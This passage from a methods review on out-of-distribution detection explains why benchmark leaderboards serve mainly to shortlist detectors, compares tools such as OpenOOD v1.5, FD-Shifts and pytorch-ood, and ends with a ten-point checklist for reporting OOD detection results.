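Leaderboards exist because results from separate papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed did not consistently use the same in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets. A shared benchmark shows whether a new method improves on older ones under the same conditions, which is useful to researchers even if the top-ranked method is never deployed.

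A benchmark ranking is much weaker evidence about a particular deployment than about the datasets and models tested. De la Jara and colleagues found that detector rankings reversed across seventeen ID datasets, and the winner was usually clear. When they compared five detectors on 13 groups of datasets with three models, one detector was best with a probability above 95% in 33 of the 39 cases. They recommend reporting the worst dataset and testing again whenever the data or the model changes. Lee and Kang used ImageNet-1K as the ID data throughout, and the average AUROC of the energy score still ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% across 11 networks.

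A leaderboard is therefore a good way to make a shortlist. A user can take a few detectors that do well on similar data, add the maximum softmax probability, and test them all on the network and ID data they will use. The test still needs OOD data, and the user has to guess what kinds are likely.

### What current tools support

OpenOOD v1.5 handles much of steps 7 to 10. It provides separate OOD images and near-OOD and far-OOD results, searches for settings automatically, trains each method three times on its smaller benchmarks, and publishes results for each dataset online. Its standard metrics are AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, so users have to add referral curves and realistic base rates themselves.

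FD-Shifts, the open-source code of Jaeger and colleagues, fills part of this gap. It tests error detection under several kinds of distribution shift and includes Traub and colleagues' implementation of AUGRC.

*pytorch-ood* (Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier, 2026) presents a unified library for OOD detection in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. A shared library makes it easier to run many detectors on one trained network (step 6) and reduces the risk that differences between implementations affect the results. Researchers still have to decide what a score is for and which OOD inputs are likely.

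### Reporting checklist

1. **Decision:** what the user does when the score is high, and whether the aim is to find errors, new classes or both.
2. **Referral:** the risk–coverage or referral curve, with the range of referral rates the user can afford.
3. **Base rate:** the share of OOD inputs in the test, and the expected false alarms at realistic shares.
4. **Threshold:** one threshold for all test sets, how it was set, both error rates and which class is positive.
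5. **Controls:** the one factor that changes, and everything that stays the same.
6. **Network:** the exact architecture, weights, training recipe and accuracy.
7. **Effort:** simple baselines, number of settings tried for each method, running time and memory.
8. **OOD data:** the sources and classes used for training, tuning and testing, with checks for overlap and contamination.
9. **Variation:** the number of training runs, and intervals for the differences between methods.
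10. **Results:** near-OOD, far-OOD and worst-dataset scores beside the mean, and how the mean was calculated.
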